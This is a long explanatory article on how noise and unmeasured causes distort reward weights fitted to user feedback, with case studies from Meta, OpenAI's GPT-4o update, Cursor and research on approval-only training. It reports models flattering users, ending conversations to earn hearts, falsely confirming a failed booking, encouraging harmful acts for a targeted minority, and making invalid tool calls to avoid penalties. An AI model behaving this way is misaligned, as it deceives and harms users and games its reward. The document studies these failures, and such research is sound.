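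Don-Yehiya and colleagues also had a stronger model rewrite the criticised answers to address the complaints, but a reward model usually scored answers written from scratch higher. They blame the evaluation, since automated judges tend to favour changes of style over corrections. This plausibly explains the result for the rewritten answers, but it cannot explain why users praised harmful answers.

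Flattery is a more general problem. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025) reports that participants rated sycophantic responses 9% higher in quality and said they were 13% more likely to use the model again for similar questions. If they act on that intention, counting return visits will also favour flattery. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026), 500 people tried three chatbots, and 54.6% chose to continue with the sycophantic one. They tended to say it understood them best, but were no more likely than the other participants to say it gave the most useful advice.

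Paid annotators have similar weaknesses. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* (2026) cites evidence that human preference data can favour responses that agree with the user even when they are no more truthful. Annotators can at least follow instructions and take time to check facts, but their judgements then depend on the instructions. OpenAI's experts knew its policies, so it is unsurprising that their reward model came closer to what OpenAI wanted.

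Users' behaviour is probably better evidence for some criteria than for others. Users can best judge whether a response did what they asked, and a programmer who keeps a piece of code has usually had some chance to see whether it works. Users are much less able to notice a false statement about medicine or a risk to someone else. A company that fits every weight to clicks, or trains on predicted approval as Meta did with "Love" reactions, lets users decide how much accuracy counts, even though they often cannot tell whether an answer is accurate. It could instead fit the weights for clarity and tone to users' reactions, and use expert checks to set the weights for correctness and safety.

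## What does noise do to the fitted weights?

A company that fits the weights for tone and clarity to users' reactions will get some of them wrong. Wrong outcome labels and near-duplicate criteria mainly add variance, which shrinks as the company collects more data. Noisy criterion scores and unmeasured causes of satisfaction produce bias, which more data won't remove.

### Wrong outcome labels

Take a linear probability model, in which the chance p of a thumbs-up is a constant plus a weighted sum of the criterion scores. Suppose a random 20% of the labels are wrong because users misclick or react to something unrelated. The chance of observing a thumbs-up is then

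0.8p + 0.2(1 − p) = 0.2 + 0.6p

An answer that 70% of users like now shows 62% approval, and one that 40% like shows 44%. The gap falls from 30 points to 18, which is 60% of its true size. Every weight shrinks by the same factor, so the ratios between weights and the ranking of answers don't change.

When approval is near 50%, the labels vary as much with noise as without it, so the standard errors stay about the same while the weights shrink to 60% of their noise-free size. Restoring the original precision relative to the size of the weights takes about 2.8 times as many labels (1/0.6²).

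In a Bradley-Terry model the shrinkage is less even. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) adds noise to that model by assuming that a share of choices are coin flips. Having 20% of labels wrong is equivalent to having 40% coin flips, which makes a true preference of 60% appear as 56% and one of 95% appear as 77%. On the log-odds scale that the model fits, the 60% preference keeps about 60% of its strength and the 95% preference only 41%, so criteria that produce lopsided choices can lose somewhat more weight than others. A different kind of noise halves every weight exactly. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) simulates labellers who behave as if every two options were half as far apart in quality, so they label a pair correctly 75% of the time when they would otherwise have done so 90% of the time.

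Uniform shrinkage still matters if the reward contains anything that did not shrink. With a KL penalty, cutting all the weights to 60% has the same effect on the policy as raising β by two-thirds. If the company adds a safety score with a hand-set weight, the same shrinkage will make safety count two-thirds more relative to the fitted criteria than the company intended.

All this assumes that the errors have nothing to do with the criteria. Differences in who reacts, and to what, break that assumption.

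### A noisy criterion score

Suppose users' satisfaction depends only on whether an answer is correct, so correctness has a true weight of 1 and confident tone has a true weight of 0. Both have a variance of 1, and they correlate at 0.6 because correct answers tend to sound confident. The judge scores tone perfectly, but its correctness score is the true value plus a random error with a variance of 1. Half the variance in that score is therefore error, so its reliability is 0.5.

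The correctness score has a variance of 2. Its covariance with tone is still 0.6, since random error correlates with nothing. Satisfaction has a covariance of 1 with the correctness score and 0.6 with tone. Least squares then chooses the weights a (correctness) and b (tone) that satisfy

2a + 0.6b = 1

0.6a + b = 0.6

The lower equation gives b = 0.6(1 − a). Putting this into the upper one gives 1.64a = 0.64, so a = 0.39 and b = 0.37. Tone, which users don't care about at all, gets almost as much weight as correctness.

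With an error variance of v, the same steps give a = 0.64/(0.64 + v) and b = 0.6v/(0.64 + v).

| Error variance | Reliability of correctness score | Weight on correctness | Weight on tone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| 0.25 | 0.80 | 0.72 | 0.17 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 0.39 | 0.37 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.18 | 0.49 |

Tone gets weight because it carries information about the part of correctness that the judge missed. The biased weights account for 61% of the variation in satisfaction that correctness causes, while the noisy correctness score alone accounts for 50%. This makes the bias hard to notice, because a test on held-out answers would favour the biased weights. The harm comes in training, when the policy can gain 0.37 in reward for each unit of tone by learning to sound more confident without being right more often.

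When a control variable is measured with noise, more data makes the wrong conclusion more certain. Westfall and Yarkoni (2016), in *Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think*, simulated 120 summer days on which heat raised both ice cream sales and deaths in swimming pools. The link between ice cream and deaths disappeared when they controlled for the recorded temperature, but when they controlled for people's ratings of how hot it felt, with a reliability of 0.40, ice cream still appeared to predict deaths in 92% of 10,000 repetitions. In another setting, with 30,000 observations, modest correlations of 0.2 and a respectable reliability of 0.8, a test that should give a false positive 5% of the time gave one 25% of the time.

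In the tone example, improving the correctness judge alone always helps, because tone's weight rises steadily when only the correctness score gets noisier. When both scores get noisier together, tone's weight rises and then falls, from 0.12 to 0.16 and back to 0.12 at error variances of 0.25, 1 and 3. Westfall and Yarkoni reported a similar peak in false positives at middling reliability, which would mean that a slightly better judge could make matters worse. *Adjusting for covariates representing potential confounders, mediators, or competing predictors* calls this pattern an artefact, using derivations that don't force both predictors to be equally reliable. The tone example fits that explanation, since its peak appears only when both scores get noisier.

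Real judges' errors are also partly systematic. *LLM Judges as Raters* (2026) measured halo, the tendency for an impression of one trait to affect the scores for others, in 12 language models marking student essays. After controlling for the essays' overall quality, the study found that scores for different traits still correlated at 0.26 on average, ranging from 0.15 to 0.49 across judges. Halo can push a weight the other way, even below zero. If the outcome depends only on correctness, and a judge adds half the tone score to an otherwise perfect correctness score, least squares gives correctness a weight of 1 and tone a weight of −0.5. These weights exactly undo this judge's mistake but would be wrong for a judge with different errors.

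A poor enough measure can hide a preference altogether. Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026), in *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, reanalysed PRISM, a dataset in which 1,396 people said which qualities they valued in AI and then rated 29,347 responses. People who valued a quality more favoured responses from models that other participants saw as strong on it, but not responses that scored higher on a text measure designed to capture the same quality. A developer with only the text measures might have concluded that people don't reward what they say they value.

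### Causes that no criterion measures

Suppose users also like answers that agree with them, but no criterion measures agreement. With one criterion in the fit,

fitted weight = true weight + (effect of the missing cause) × (its change per unit of the criterion)

Suppose friendliness is worth 0.2, agreement is worth 0.8, and each extra unit of friendliness comes with half a unit of agreement. If agreement is left out of the fit, friendliness gets a weight of 0.2 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.6. With several criteria, the fit spreads the missing effect over the ones that correlate with it when the others are held fixed. The noisy judge was a special case in which the missing cause was the part of correctness that the judge's score didn't capture.

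*Estimating Causal Effects from Data Generated by Stochastic Algorithms* (2026) derives the same bias term for fundraising pitches that an algorithm matches to each reader. The bias is the product of how strongly the algorithm sorts readers by their taste for concrete pitches and how much that taste affects whether they donate, so it disappears only if one of these is zero. *Preference Learning for AI Alignment* (2025) describes a similar problem in chat assistants, where a user's expertise can affect both the text they see and the response they prefer. If experts ask harder questions, get longer answers and rate them more strictly, length will appear to make answers worse.

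Comparing answers to the same prompt from the same person controls for differences between users, but not for unmeasured differences between the answers. When Chen and colleagues made this comparison, features the survey had not asked about, such as length, formatting and refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with ratings as the text measures of the qualities it did ask about. A fit that left out such features would attribute their effects to whichever criteria are correlated with them.

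### Criteria that nearly duplicate each other

A rubric might contain both "is clear" and "is easy to follow". Suppose their standardised scores correlate at 0.95, each has a true weight of 0.3, and everything else that affects the outcome has a standard deviation of 1. For two criteria with correlation r and n answers, the standard errors are

each weight: 1/√(n(1 − r²))

sum of the weights: √(2/(n(1 + r)))

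With 400 answers, the standard error is 0.16 for each weight but only 0.05 for their sum. One sample might give weights of 0.46 and 0.14, and the next 0.17 and 0.42. The total is near 0.6 in both because the two scores usually rise together in the data, which makes their combined effect easy to estimate. Very few answers have only one score rise, so the separate effects are hard to estimate. How the total is split between the weights makes little difference when ranking answers like those in the sample, but it matters if training raises one score without the other.

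Real criteria overlap less than this. In *Evaluating Deep Research Agents on Expert Consulting Work* (2026), the correlations between five criteria ranged from 0.45 to 0.74 and averaged about 0.60, and the paper suggests that the criteria measure two or three underlying qualities. At this level of overlap, judge noise is a bigger danger than the increase in standard errors. A correlation of 0.6 between two criteria raises the standard errors by only 25%, but in the tone example the same correlation was enough for judge noise to move almost half the weight to the wrong criterion.

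### Regularisation and perturbed scores

Regularisation penalises large weights, which reduces variance but does not remove bias. Ridge regression, which penalises the sum of the squared weights, works well on duplicate criteria. In the clarity example, a penalty that shrinks the sum of the two weights by only 2.5% halves the difference between them and reduces the standard error of each from 0.16 to 0.08.

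A ridge penalty does little to reduce the weight on tone relative to correctness. A penalty equivalent to adding an error variance of 1 to both scores gives weights of 0.29 for correctness and 0.21 for tone, and even the strongest ridge penalty cannot push the weight on tone below 60% of the weight on correctness. The equivalence is exact for linear regression, and *Dropout Training as Adaptive Regularization* (2013) restates the known result that adding random noise to the predictors amounts to ridge regression.

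That result helps to interpret a method for coding agents in *Before the Rollout Ends* (Yao, Zeng and colleagues, September 2026). A judge scores unfinished attempts at a programming task on several criteria, and the weights for each task are meant to rank the attempts in the same order as their eventual test results. To make the weights robust to judging noise, Yao and colleagues perturb the judge's criterion scores. Each score, on a five-level scale from 1 to 5, drops one level with 10% probability, rises one level with 10% probability and otherwise stays the same, without leaving the scale. They make 200 perturbed sets and choose the weights that order the most pairs of attempts correctly on average. They do not perturb the test results, which are the outcomes.

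Perturbing the scores favours spreading the weight across criteria. If we ignore the limits at 1 and 5, perturbation adds 0.2 to the variance of each score. It also adds 0.2 to the variance of the composite score if all the weight is on one criterion, but only 0.05 if four criteria share the weight equally. Spreading the weight therefore protects against an error by the judge on any one criterion, though it doesn't correct the errors already in the scores.

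The fitted weights ordered 72.9% of 3,410 held-out pairs correctly, compared with 66.4% for the weights assigned by OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. This gain is larger than most of those Fan and colleagues found from fitting. It would probably be smaller on new attempts, because Yao and colleagues split the data by pair rather than by attempt, so the same attempt could appear in both the training and test sets. They also don't report weights fitted without perturbation, and the gain may come entirely from fitting to outcomes rather than from the perturbation.

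Sharing data between users can also reduce variance. Chen and colleagues found stable differences in how much individuals rewarded length and other features, but could not estimate each person's weights well from a median of six conversations per person. Personal information improved predictions of held-out choices by at most 0.13 percentage points, while a better model of all users pooled together improved them by 1.11 points.

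### Judging the same answer several times

Averaging repeated verdicts reduces the bias from a noisy score if their errors are independent. Averaging four such verdicts would cut the error variance in the tone example from 1 to 0.25 and move the weights to 0.72 and 0.17.

Repeats also reveal how noisy a criterion is. *RAR²* (2026), a method from researchers at Tencent and three universities, uses them to filter yes-or-no criteria. If q is the chance that the judge passes a given response, the variance of single verdicts is

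variance of q across responses + average of q(1 − q)

where the variance of q reflects stable differences between responses and the average of q(1 − q) is judging noise. Imagine one criterion on which the judge always passes half the responses and always fails the rest, and another on which it flips a coin every time. Single verdicts have a variance of 0.25 in both cases and can't tell them apart. With five verdicts per response, the stable criterion produces only fives and zeros, while the coin flips produce mostly twos and threes.

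RAR² judges 16 responses five times each on every criterion. It then estimates the probability that stable differences account for at least half the variance in the five-verdict averages. If this probability is below 55%, it drops the criterion for that prompt, and the other criteria keep their relative weights. It always keeps criteria with weights of 8 or more and those with too little evidence to decide.

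The baseline also averaged five verdicts, so the comparison isolates the effect of dropping criteria. Across five test sets, the average score rose from 30.6 to 33.7 with a 4-billion-parameter policy and from 43.9 to 47.5 with a 30-billion-parameter one. Removing the same share of criteria at random lowered every score. Raising the threshold to 70%, which removed 26% of the medical criteria, also lowered every score. The judge that supplied the rewards also graded these tests, but experts who didn't know which policy was which also favored the filtered one. On 100 medical questions, they preferred the filtered policy on 72 and the baseline on 9. On 100 finance and law questions, they preferred the filtered policy on 79 and the baseline on 18.

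The paper also reports that, on finance and law, pass-or-fail disagreements between the main judge and experts fell from 27.8% of verdicts to 1.8%. This is hard to explain. The filter and the experts together set aside only about 16% of the verdicts, and the filter doesn't alter the ones it keeps, so dropping criteria cannot account for a 26-point fall.

Dropping a noisy criterion also doesn't repair weights that noise has distorted. The correctness score in the tone example has a reliability of 0.5, exactly RAR²'s cutoff. If a company dropped that score and refitted, tone would get a weight of 0.6 and all the credit. The rule that protects heavily weighted criteria guards against this only if someone has already given correctness a large weight.

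Averaging a judge's verdicts doesn't remove errors it makes consistently. When RAR²'s judge always gave its most likely answer, its verdicts became more stable but its agreement with experts fell by more than 15%. *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges* (2026) argues that answering questions about the judge itself requires correct labels or varied wordings of its instructions. Using correct labels, the paper found that one judge accepted 10.4% of the required elements that were absent and rejected only 0.1% of those that were present. Asking the same judge again would mostly reproduce that leniency.

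Using different judges helps less than their number suggests. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), errors were so strongly correlated that a panel of nine was equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item on average. In the tone example, nine independent judges would move the weights to 0.85 and 0.09, while the equivalent of 2.2 would move them to 0.58 and 0.25. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion about panels made of copies of one model. Forecasts of the panels' accuracy were typically off by 8 or 9 percentage points when they assumed independence, and by less than one point when they allowed for correlated errors.

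### Correcting for measurement error

If the error variance is known, a developer can subtract it from the noisy score's variance. In the tone example, replacing the 2 in the upper equation with 2 − 1 = 1 gives weights of exactly 1 and 0. *Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* describes an equivalent correction for the noisy score's own weight. With tone held fixed, the score's variance is 1.64, of which 1 is error, so multiplying the fitted weight of 0.39 by 1.64/0.64 gives 1.

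The correction removes bias but increases variance, since multiplying the weight by 2.56 multiplies its standard error too. It is also sensitive to the estimate of the error. If repeated verdicts capture only half of the error, because the judge keeps making the same mistakes, the corrected weights are 0.56 and 0.26. If the developer overestimates the error at 1.3, the corrected weights are 1.88 and −0.53.

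In simulation-extrapolation (SIMEX), the developer adds more noise to the score, typically with 0.5, 1, 1.5 and 2 times the error variance, refits the weights each time, and extrapolates the trend back to zero error. Yao and colleagues' method also adds noise but leaves out the extrapolation, which is the step that corrects bias. The SIMEX estimates depend on the type of curve used to extrapolate. In the tone example, a quadratic gives weights of 0.62 and 0.23, which is better than no correction but still far from 1 and 0.

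Researchers have begun to apply such corrections to AI-generated scores. *Inference for Regression with Variables Generated by AI or Machine Learning* (2024) shows that treating these scores as ordinary data biases the coefficients, and offers two corrections. *What Makes a Good Response?* (2026) used SIMEX in a study of what makes answers useful in research interviews. Some criteria lost statistical significance, but relevance to the research question remained by far the strongest predictor. None of these methods accounts for unmeasured causes.

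### Changing one criterion at random

An experiment can deal with unmeasured causes as well. The company rewrites some answers to sound more confident without changing their content, and decides at random which version each user sees. Random assignment makes correctness, agreement and the user's expertise the same on average in both groups. In the tone example, satisfaction would not change, and tone would get its true weight of 0. The same approach separates duplicate criteria if a rewrite can change one without the other. The rewrites need checking, because removing a justified "probably" makes an answer less correct, and any rewrite may change the style in other ways. The company can control for the side effects of rewriting by rewriting both versions and making only one sound more confident.

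Randomisation removes bias, but it needs a lot of data. To have an 80% chance of detecting a two-point change in an approval rate near 50%, the company needs about 10,000 ratings for each version. If one user in a hundred leaves a rating, the company must serve about two million answers across both versions for a single criterion.

Large companies may already have suitable experiments. *Learning the Covariance of Treatment Effects Across Many Weak Experiments* (Bibaut, Chou and colleagues, 2024) describes how Netflix learns weights for short-term measures of engagement from past randomised tests. Each test gives an estimated effect on each short-term measure and on the long-term goal, and a regression across tests shows which short-term effects are associated with long-term ones. An AI company could do the same with past changes to its assistant, using criterion scores as the short-term measures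 and user retention as the long-term goal.

The obvious regression is still biased when the effects are small. Chance differences between the users in each group affect the estimates for both the short-term measure and the goal, so the fitted weight partly reflects the ordinary correlation between the two across users. Suppose the true weight is 0.2, the correlation across users would give 0.8, and noise makes up half the variance in the estimated effects on the short-term measure. The regression gives 0.5, even with more tests of the same size. One of Bibaut and colleagues' corrections pairs each user's data with an average effect computed without that user, so that no one's chance variation is multiplied by itself. With this correction, the estimate gets closer to the true weight as more tests are added.

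Even then, the weights reflect cause and effect only if the changes affected the long-term goal solely through the measured criteria, or if their other effects on the goal were unrelated to their effects on those criteria. If most updates that made an assistant friendlier also made it more agreeable, the weight on friendliness would again include the effect of agreeableness.

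## What happened when user approval was given more weight?

*Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) describes an experiment in which Meta randomly assigned users to three versions of its chat assistant. The versions differed only in how much weight their training gave to predicted user approval. OpenAI also gave user approval more influence in an April 2025 ChatGPT update, which it withdrew within days, but it has not published a similar comparison.

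### Predicting heart reactions

Users of the Meta AI chatbot can react to a message by pressing and holding it. Han and colleagues used the heart, which Meta calls a Love reaction, as their outcome signal. Users give one to only about 0.1% of messages, but Meta has enough traffic for that to yield plenty of data, and a heart is a fairly clear sign of approval.

They also wanted a signal associated with long-term satisfaction, so they checked whether people who reacted on their first day were still using the chatbot 8 to 14 days later. Their logistic regression controlled for differences between users, such as how many prompts they sent on the first day. A heart ratio ten percentage points higher was associated with 8% higher odds of staying. The odds were 5% higher for thumbs-up and 7% lower for thumbs-down.

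This only weakly supports the choice, because people who already like chatbots probably give more hearts and also come back more often. The association is also tiny at realistic rates. If the ratio means hearts per message, ten percentage points is a hundred times the average. Meta's experiment later raised the rate from 0.1% to at most 0.128%. Even if hearts did cause people to stay, the regression implies that this rise would increase the odds of their staying by only about 0.02%.

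The reward model is an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 that reads a message and up to ten earlier turns and predicts the chance that the user will give the message a heart. Han and colleagues trained it on a million messages, oversampling those with hearts until they made up 10% of the data. On later conversations its AUC was 0.85. The labels come from unrelated conversations, so the data contain no pairs of answers to the same prompt. To test how much this reduces accuracy, the researchers took a public set of paired comparisons, discarded one answer from each pair and trained a reward model on the remaining good-or-bad labels. It was only about 3% less accurate at choosing between answers than a model trained on the pairs.

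They then tested whether the heart model could predict the effect of a new release. They used it to score the answers that ten versions of the assistant gave to the same 10,000 prompts, and compared each version's average score with the change in how often users gave hearts in a live A/B test, which assigns users at random to the new version or the current one. The correlation was 0.95. With only ten versions, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.80 to 0.99, but even the lower end is a strong correlation. Meta had not trained any of the ten versions to earn hearts, so the result supports using the model to screen ordinary updates but is much weaker evidence about how well it would predict hearts for a policy trained to maximize the model's score.

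### Three weights compared

For training, Han and colleagues added a reward model for helpfulness, based on annotators' comparisons, and another for safety. They fixed the weights at 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety, and gave hearts a weight of 0, 0.1 or 0.3.

Each of the three reward models had its own set of prompts, so these weights did not combine scores for the same response. A response to a prompt from the hearts set received only a heart score. The policy wrote four responses to each prompt, and training favoured the one that scored highest. The weight on hearts therefore determined how much that task counted in training, and answers to its prompts could become less helpful without being penalised. The researchers tried different weights by hand and compared the results, rather than fitting the weights to an outcome.

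| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on hearts | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Change in live heart rate | none | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe answers to safety prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
| Needless refusals | 14.9% | 13.8% | 14.6% |
| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

Han and colleagues put the loss of helpfulness at 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one. Preference rates are more useful than percentage losses here, because Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero. A gap of 0.07 means that annotators would prefer the baseline's answer to the moderate version's about 52% of the time, and a gap of 0.25 means they would prefer it to the aggressive version's about 56% of the time. The 56% rate is large for a model update. In *CharacterFlywheel*, a report on another Meta chatbot, Nie,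 Guan and colleagues (2026) found that human judges preferred each new pre-launch version to the one before it only 50.2% to 52.5% of the time.

The confidence intervals for the heart rates are easier to follow as counts. Each version answered at least a million prompts. At a rate of 0.1%, the baseline earned about 1,000 hearts per million prompts, the moderate version 97 more and the aggressive version 280 more. If every prompt is an independent trial, the standard error of the difference between two counts is roughly the square root of their sum, which is 46 for 1,000 and 1,097. The 95% interval for the moderate version is then 97 ± 90, an increase of between 0.7% and 18.7%. For the aggressive version it is 280 ± 94, or between 19% and 37%.

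However, the prompts are not independent. Meta assigned users to versions, and a user who likes giving hearts may give several, so the true standard errors are larger. The moderate version's 9.7% rise could be chance, since it would stop being statistically significant if its standard error were 9% larger. The aggressive version's 28% rise is unlikely to be chance, because its standard error would have to triple.

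The heart model had predicted larger gains than actually occurred. Its average score rose by 18% for the moderate version and 33% for the aggressive one. Both figures fall inside the intervals, so this gap could also be due to chance.

This is the best evidence about cause among the published cases. Random assignment rules out differences between users as an explanation, and the versions differed only in one weight. But Han and colleagues describe only one trained model per weight, so some of the smaller differences, such as those in safety, may come from the randomness of training. They also don't report whether the users who gave more hearts were better off or kept using the chatbot.

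### Why goodbyes earned hearts

In Meta's data, a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as the average message to get a heart from the user, probably because satisfied users were ending their conversations. The reward model could not tell whether the heart was for the goodbye or for the good conversation before it. This is another case of an unmeasured cause, but here the policy could act on the mistake by ending conversations itself.

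Both versions trained on hearts asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. In one example, a user greeted the assistant, and the high-scoring answer said how nice it had been to chat and wished the user a wonderful day. In another, a user typed gibberish several times, and the aggressive version said goodbye after each message.

The increase in goodbyes can explain little of the 28% rise in hearts. If "bye" messages kept earning hearts at twice the average rate, raising their share from 0.72% to 2.8% would add only about 2% to the total, so the rest must come from other changes. Han and colleagues pointed to a more cheerful tone, with more exclamation marks, and found the largest gains in role-play, relationship support and casual companionship. Message length hardly changed. They had also found that the heart model was poor at distinguishing factual from non-factual answers,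 and thought it useful mainly for tone and style.

The researchers saw repetitive goodbyes only in the aggressive version and regard the moderate one as a healthy balance. But the moderate version's increase in "bye" messages was about 60% of the aggressive version's, while its gain in hearts was about a third as large. A weight can look safe on inspection even if it encourages unwanted behaviour, because that behaviour is still uncommon.

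Nie and colleagues at Meta found the same problem with thumbs-up reactions to the company's character chatbots on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users tend to click thumbs-up at the end of a conversation, where thanks and flattery are common. They also skip the reaction when the chatbot asks a clarifying question and give it to the final answer, so a model trained on these reactions prefers wordy answers over clarifying questions. Some uses, such as romantic role-play, have a different ratio of positive to negative reactions from others, so the model can also score well by recognising the use instead of judging the answer.

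Nie and colleagues concluded that models of user reactions were unsuitable as a direct reward. They used annotators' preferences as the main reward, and used predictions of whether users would give a thumbs-up or continue the conversation only to help rank candidate answers for the training data. Their goal was still to increase engagement, and seven of the eight versions they released after launch did so in week-long A/B tests.

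Version 12 was the exception. A reward model trained on user conversations scored it above its predecessor 70.7% of the time, well above the usual 50% to 65%, yet a measure of engagement among active users fell by 2.9%. Nie and colleagues attribute the drop to overfitting to the reward model. They also mention a surge in emojis, but version 11 had a similar surge and raised the same measure by 18.2%, so emojis alone cannot explain the drop.

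A policy's style can change during training even when the reward does not favor the change. When Nie and colleagues hid emojis from the reward model, the average number of emojis per response still rose from 0.2 to 0.48 over 120 training steps, because the policy copied and amplified the style of earlier turns in the conversation.

Cursor also saw gains from training its coding agent on user behaviour. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that, in an A/B test, users of the new version kept 2.28% more of its edits and sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-ups. They give no confidence intervals, and the new version also responded 10.3% faster, which may have pleased some users by itself.

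Composer also learned to avoid negative rewards by making invalid tool calls on tasks it was likely to fail, because Cursor had been discarding any example that contained one. Cursor fixed this by counting invalid calls as failures. The fix was simple because engineers can define an invalid tool call exactly, which they cannot do for an insincere compliment.

### The GPT-4o update

On 25 April 2025 OpenAI finished rolling out an update to GPT-4o, then ChatGPT's default model. The new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI changed the model's instructions on 27 April and began restoring an earlier version the next day.

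OpenAI says the update combined several changes, including a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks, better use of memory and newer data. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone. The company believes that together they weakened its primary reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

This can happen even if nobody lowers the primary signal's weight. In the rice example, the friendly answer's score rose above the accurate one's when friendliness was given more weight, even though the weight on correctness stayed the same.

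Before launch, OpenAI's offline evaluations of the new model showed no cause for concern, but none of the evaluations it used to decide on a release measured sycophancy. Users in small A/B tests seemed to like the model. Some expert testers said that its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway and later called that decision wrong.

Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) interviewed more than 40 current and former OpenAI employees for *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, an investigation for the *New York Times*. They report that OpenAI had tested a handful of candidates on users, who preferred the answers of one known internally as HH and were more likely to come back to it daily. The team responsible for ChatGPT's tone objected that HH was too eager to validate people and keep them talking.

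In its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI blamed too much attention to short-term feedback and promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily. Judging the candidates by return visits instead of clicks would not have prevented this release, because HH did well on both. A longer-term measure would have to capture something that daily return visits did not, such as regret.

OpenAI has not disclosed any of the weights, before or after the update. It also has not explained what the primary signal measures, how it turned clicks into a reward, or how strongly it optimized for that reward. It has published no comparison of models trained with and without each change, so outsiders cannot tell how much of the flattery came from the thumbs signal, from memory, or from the two combined. It is also unclear whether the thumbs signal was new, because OpenAI's first statement describes thumbs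 feedback as part of how it teaches its models, while the later one describes an additional signal introduced by this update.

The accounts also differ in certainty about the cause. OpenAI's "early assessment" is that each change may have contributed, while Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that its teams traced the problem to giving too much weight to exchanges that users liked. That explanation is plausible and fits Meta's results. But they also report that the version OpenAI restored, released in March, was one of those that its chief executive, Sam Altman, had called too sycophantic. Either user feedback already had too much influence in March, or something else was also encouraging flattery.

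Research on openly available models has not settled how much of a model's sycophancy comes from this stage of training. *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models* (2026) argues that the findings are mixed partly because of how sycophancy is measured. Many tests count how often a model changes its answer when a user disagrees, which depends both on how far the objection moves the model and on how firmly it held the answer. For example, if an objection lowers the log-odds of the right answer by 2, a model that was 60% sure drops to 17% and changes its answer, while a model that was 95% sure drops to 72% and keeps it. The paper finds that training after the initial stage mainly changes how firmly a model holds its answers. A simple count before and after approval training could therefore mistake a change in firmness for a change in how far objections move the model.

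OpenAI still faced commercial pressure to please users after the rollback. It lists less sycophancy among the advances in GPT-5, which replaced GPT-4o as the default in August 2025. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that by October the head of ChatGPT was telling employees that the safer model wasn't connecting with users, and that a memo set a goal of 5% more daily users by the end of the year.

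### When approval is the whole reward

Several months before the GPT-4o update, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied a more extreme case in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*. They trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model, with user approval as the only reward, and used other language models to play the users. In each round, they collected conversations, labelled the best-received ones thumbs-up and the worst-received ones thumbs-down, and updated the model with a method that learns from such labels without needing paired comparisons.

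In one setting, a user asked the assistant to book a ticket, and the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see. Users reacted badly when told about the error, so the assistant learned to say that the booking had succeeded. In another setting, the assistant acted as a therapist for people tempted by drugs, theft or violence, and learned to encourage that behaviour. Harmful behaviour appeared within a few rounds, even though the model had already been through safety training. Williams and colleagues found the same pattern in Google's Gemma 2 models, including one with 27 billion parameters.

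At first every simulated user rewarded harmful answers, which is unrealistic. For the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward sound advice and only a few reward harmful encouragement. Even when only 2% of users rewarded such encouragement, the model learned to identify them from information about their background and gave them that encouragement, while giving everyone else sound advice.

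A model can raise its approval rate by treating even a small minority of users differently. Suppose 98 users in 100 approve only of sound advice and two approve only of encouragement. Giving everyone sound advice earns 98% approval, and encouraging everyone earns 2%. Advising the 98 and encouraging the two earns 100%, which an A/B test would show as a two-point improvement over advising everyone. The researchers found no difference between this model and the original on the sycophancy and toxicity benchmarks they tried.

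The researchers also tried to prevent the harm. Adding standard safety data, up to three-quarters of the training set, did little to stop the harmful advice but improved the benchmark scores, so the model looked safer than it was. Having another language model remove harmful conversations from the training data often helped more. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the false confirmations, but the assistant learned to talk users out of booking, for instance by asking whether they really wanted to visit New York in that weather.

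Williams and colleagues controlled the feedback, so they can show that this kind of approval causes manipulation in the models they trained. Their results don't show how many real users give such approval, because they instructed the simulated users to give it. Unlike Meta, they also didn't combine approval with a helpfulness or safety reward, so the results don't indicate what weight on approval would be safe.

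El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, later trained models to win over simulated customers, voters and social media users. The models had explicit instructions to stay truthful. Sales rose by 6.3% and deceptive marketing by 14.0%, while votes rose by 4.9% and disinformation by 22.3%. On social media, engagement rose by 7.5% and disinformation by 188.6%. These are relative increases, so the 188.6% rise could have started from a low base.

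Evidence from real users is more limited. *Who's in Charge?* (2026) examined user feedback on conversations with Anthropic's Claude and looked for those that could disempower users in ways they would regret. Users gave a thumbs-up to conversations with moderate or severe potential for this more often than to the average conversation. This supports the assumption that some people reward answers that may harm them, but the people who have such conversations may simply be more likely to give feedback.

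An experiment with human participants in an online marketplace comes closer to testing causation. *RLHS* (2025) compared a model trained on immediate feedback with one trained on feedback that took account of later outcomes. People were marginally more satisfied with the first model initially, but their satisfaction fell sharply once they knew the outcome, and the second model served them better by an objective measure. Initial ratings correlated significantly with that measure for the second model (p = 0.0005) but not for the first (p = 0.47).

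## Why do fitted weights stop being right as the score is pushed harder?

Fitted weights describe the responses that developers fitted them to, but training on those weights produces different responses. For example, Meta's assistant began saying goodbye far more often when it was rewarded for responses that users were predicted to react to with a heart. Developers can keep the old weights, which risks over-optimisation, or refit them to the new responses, which corrects only some of the errors.

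### How quality rises and then falls

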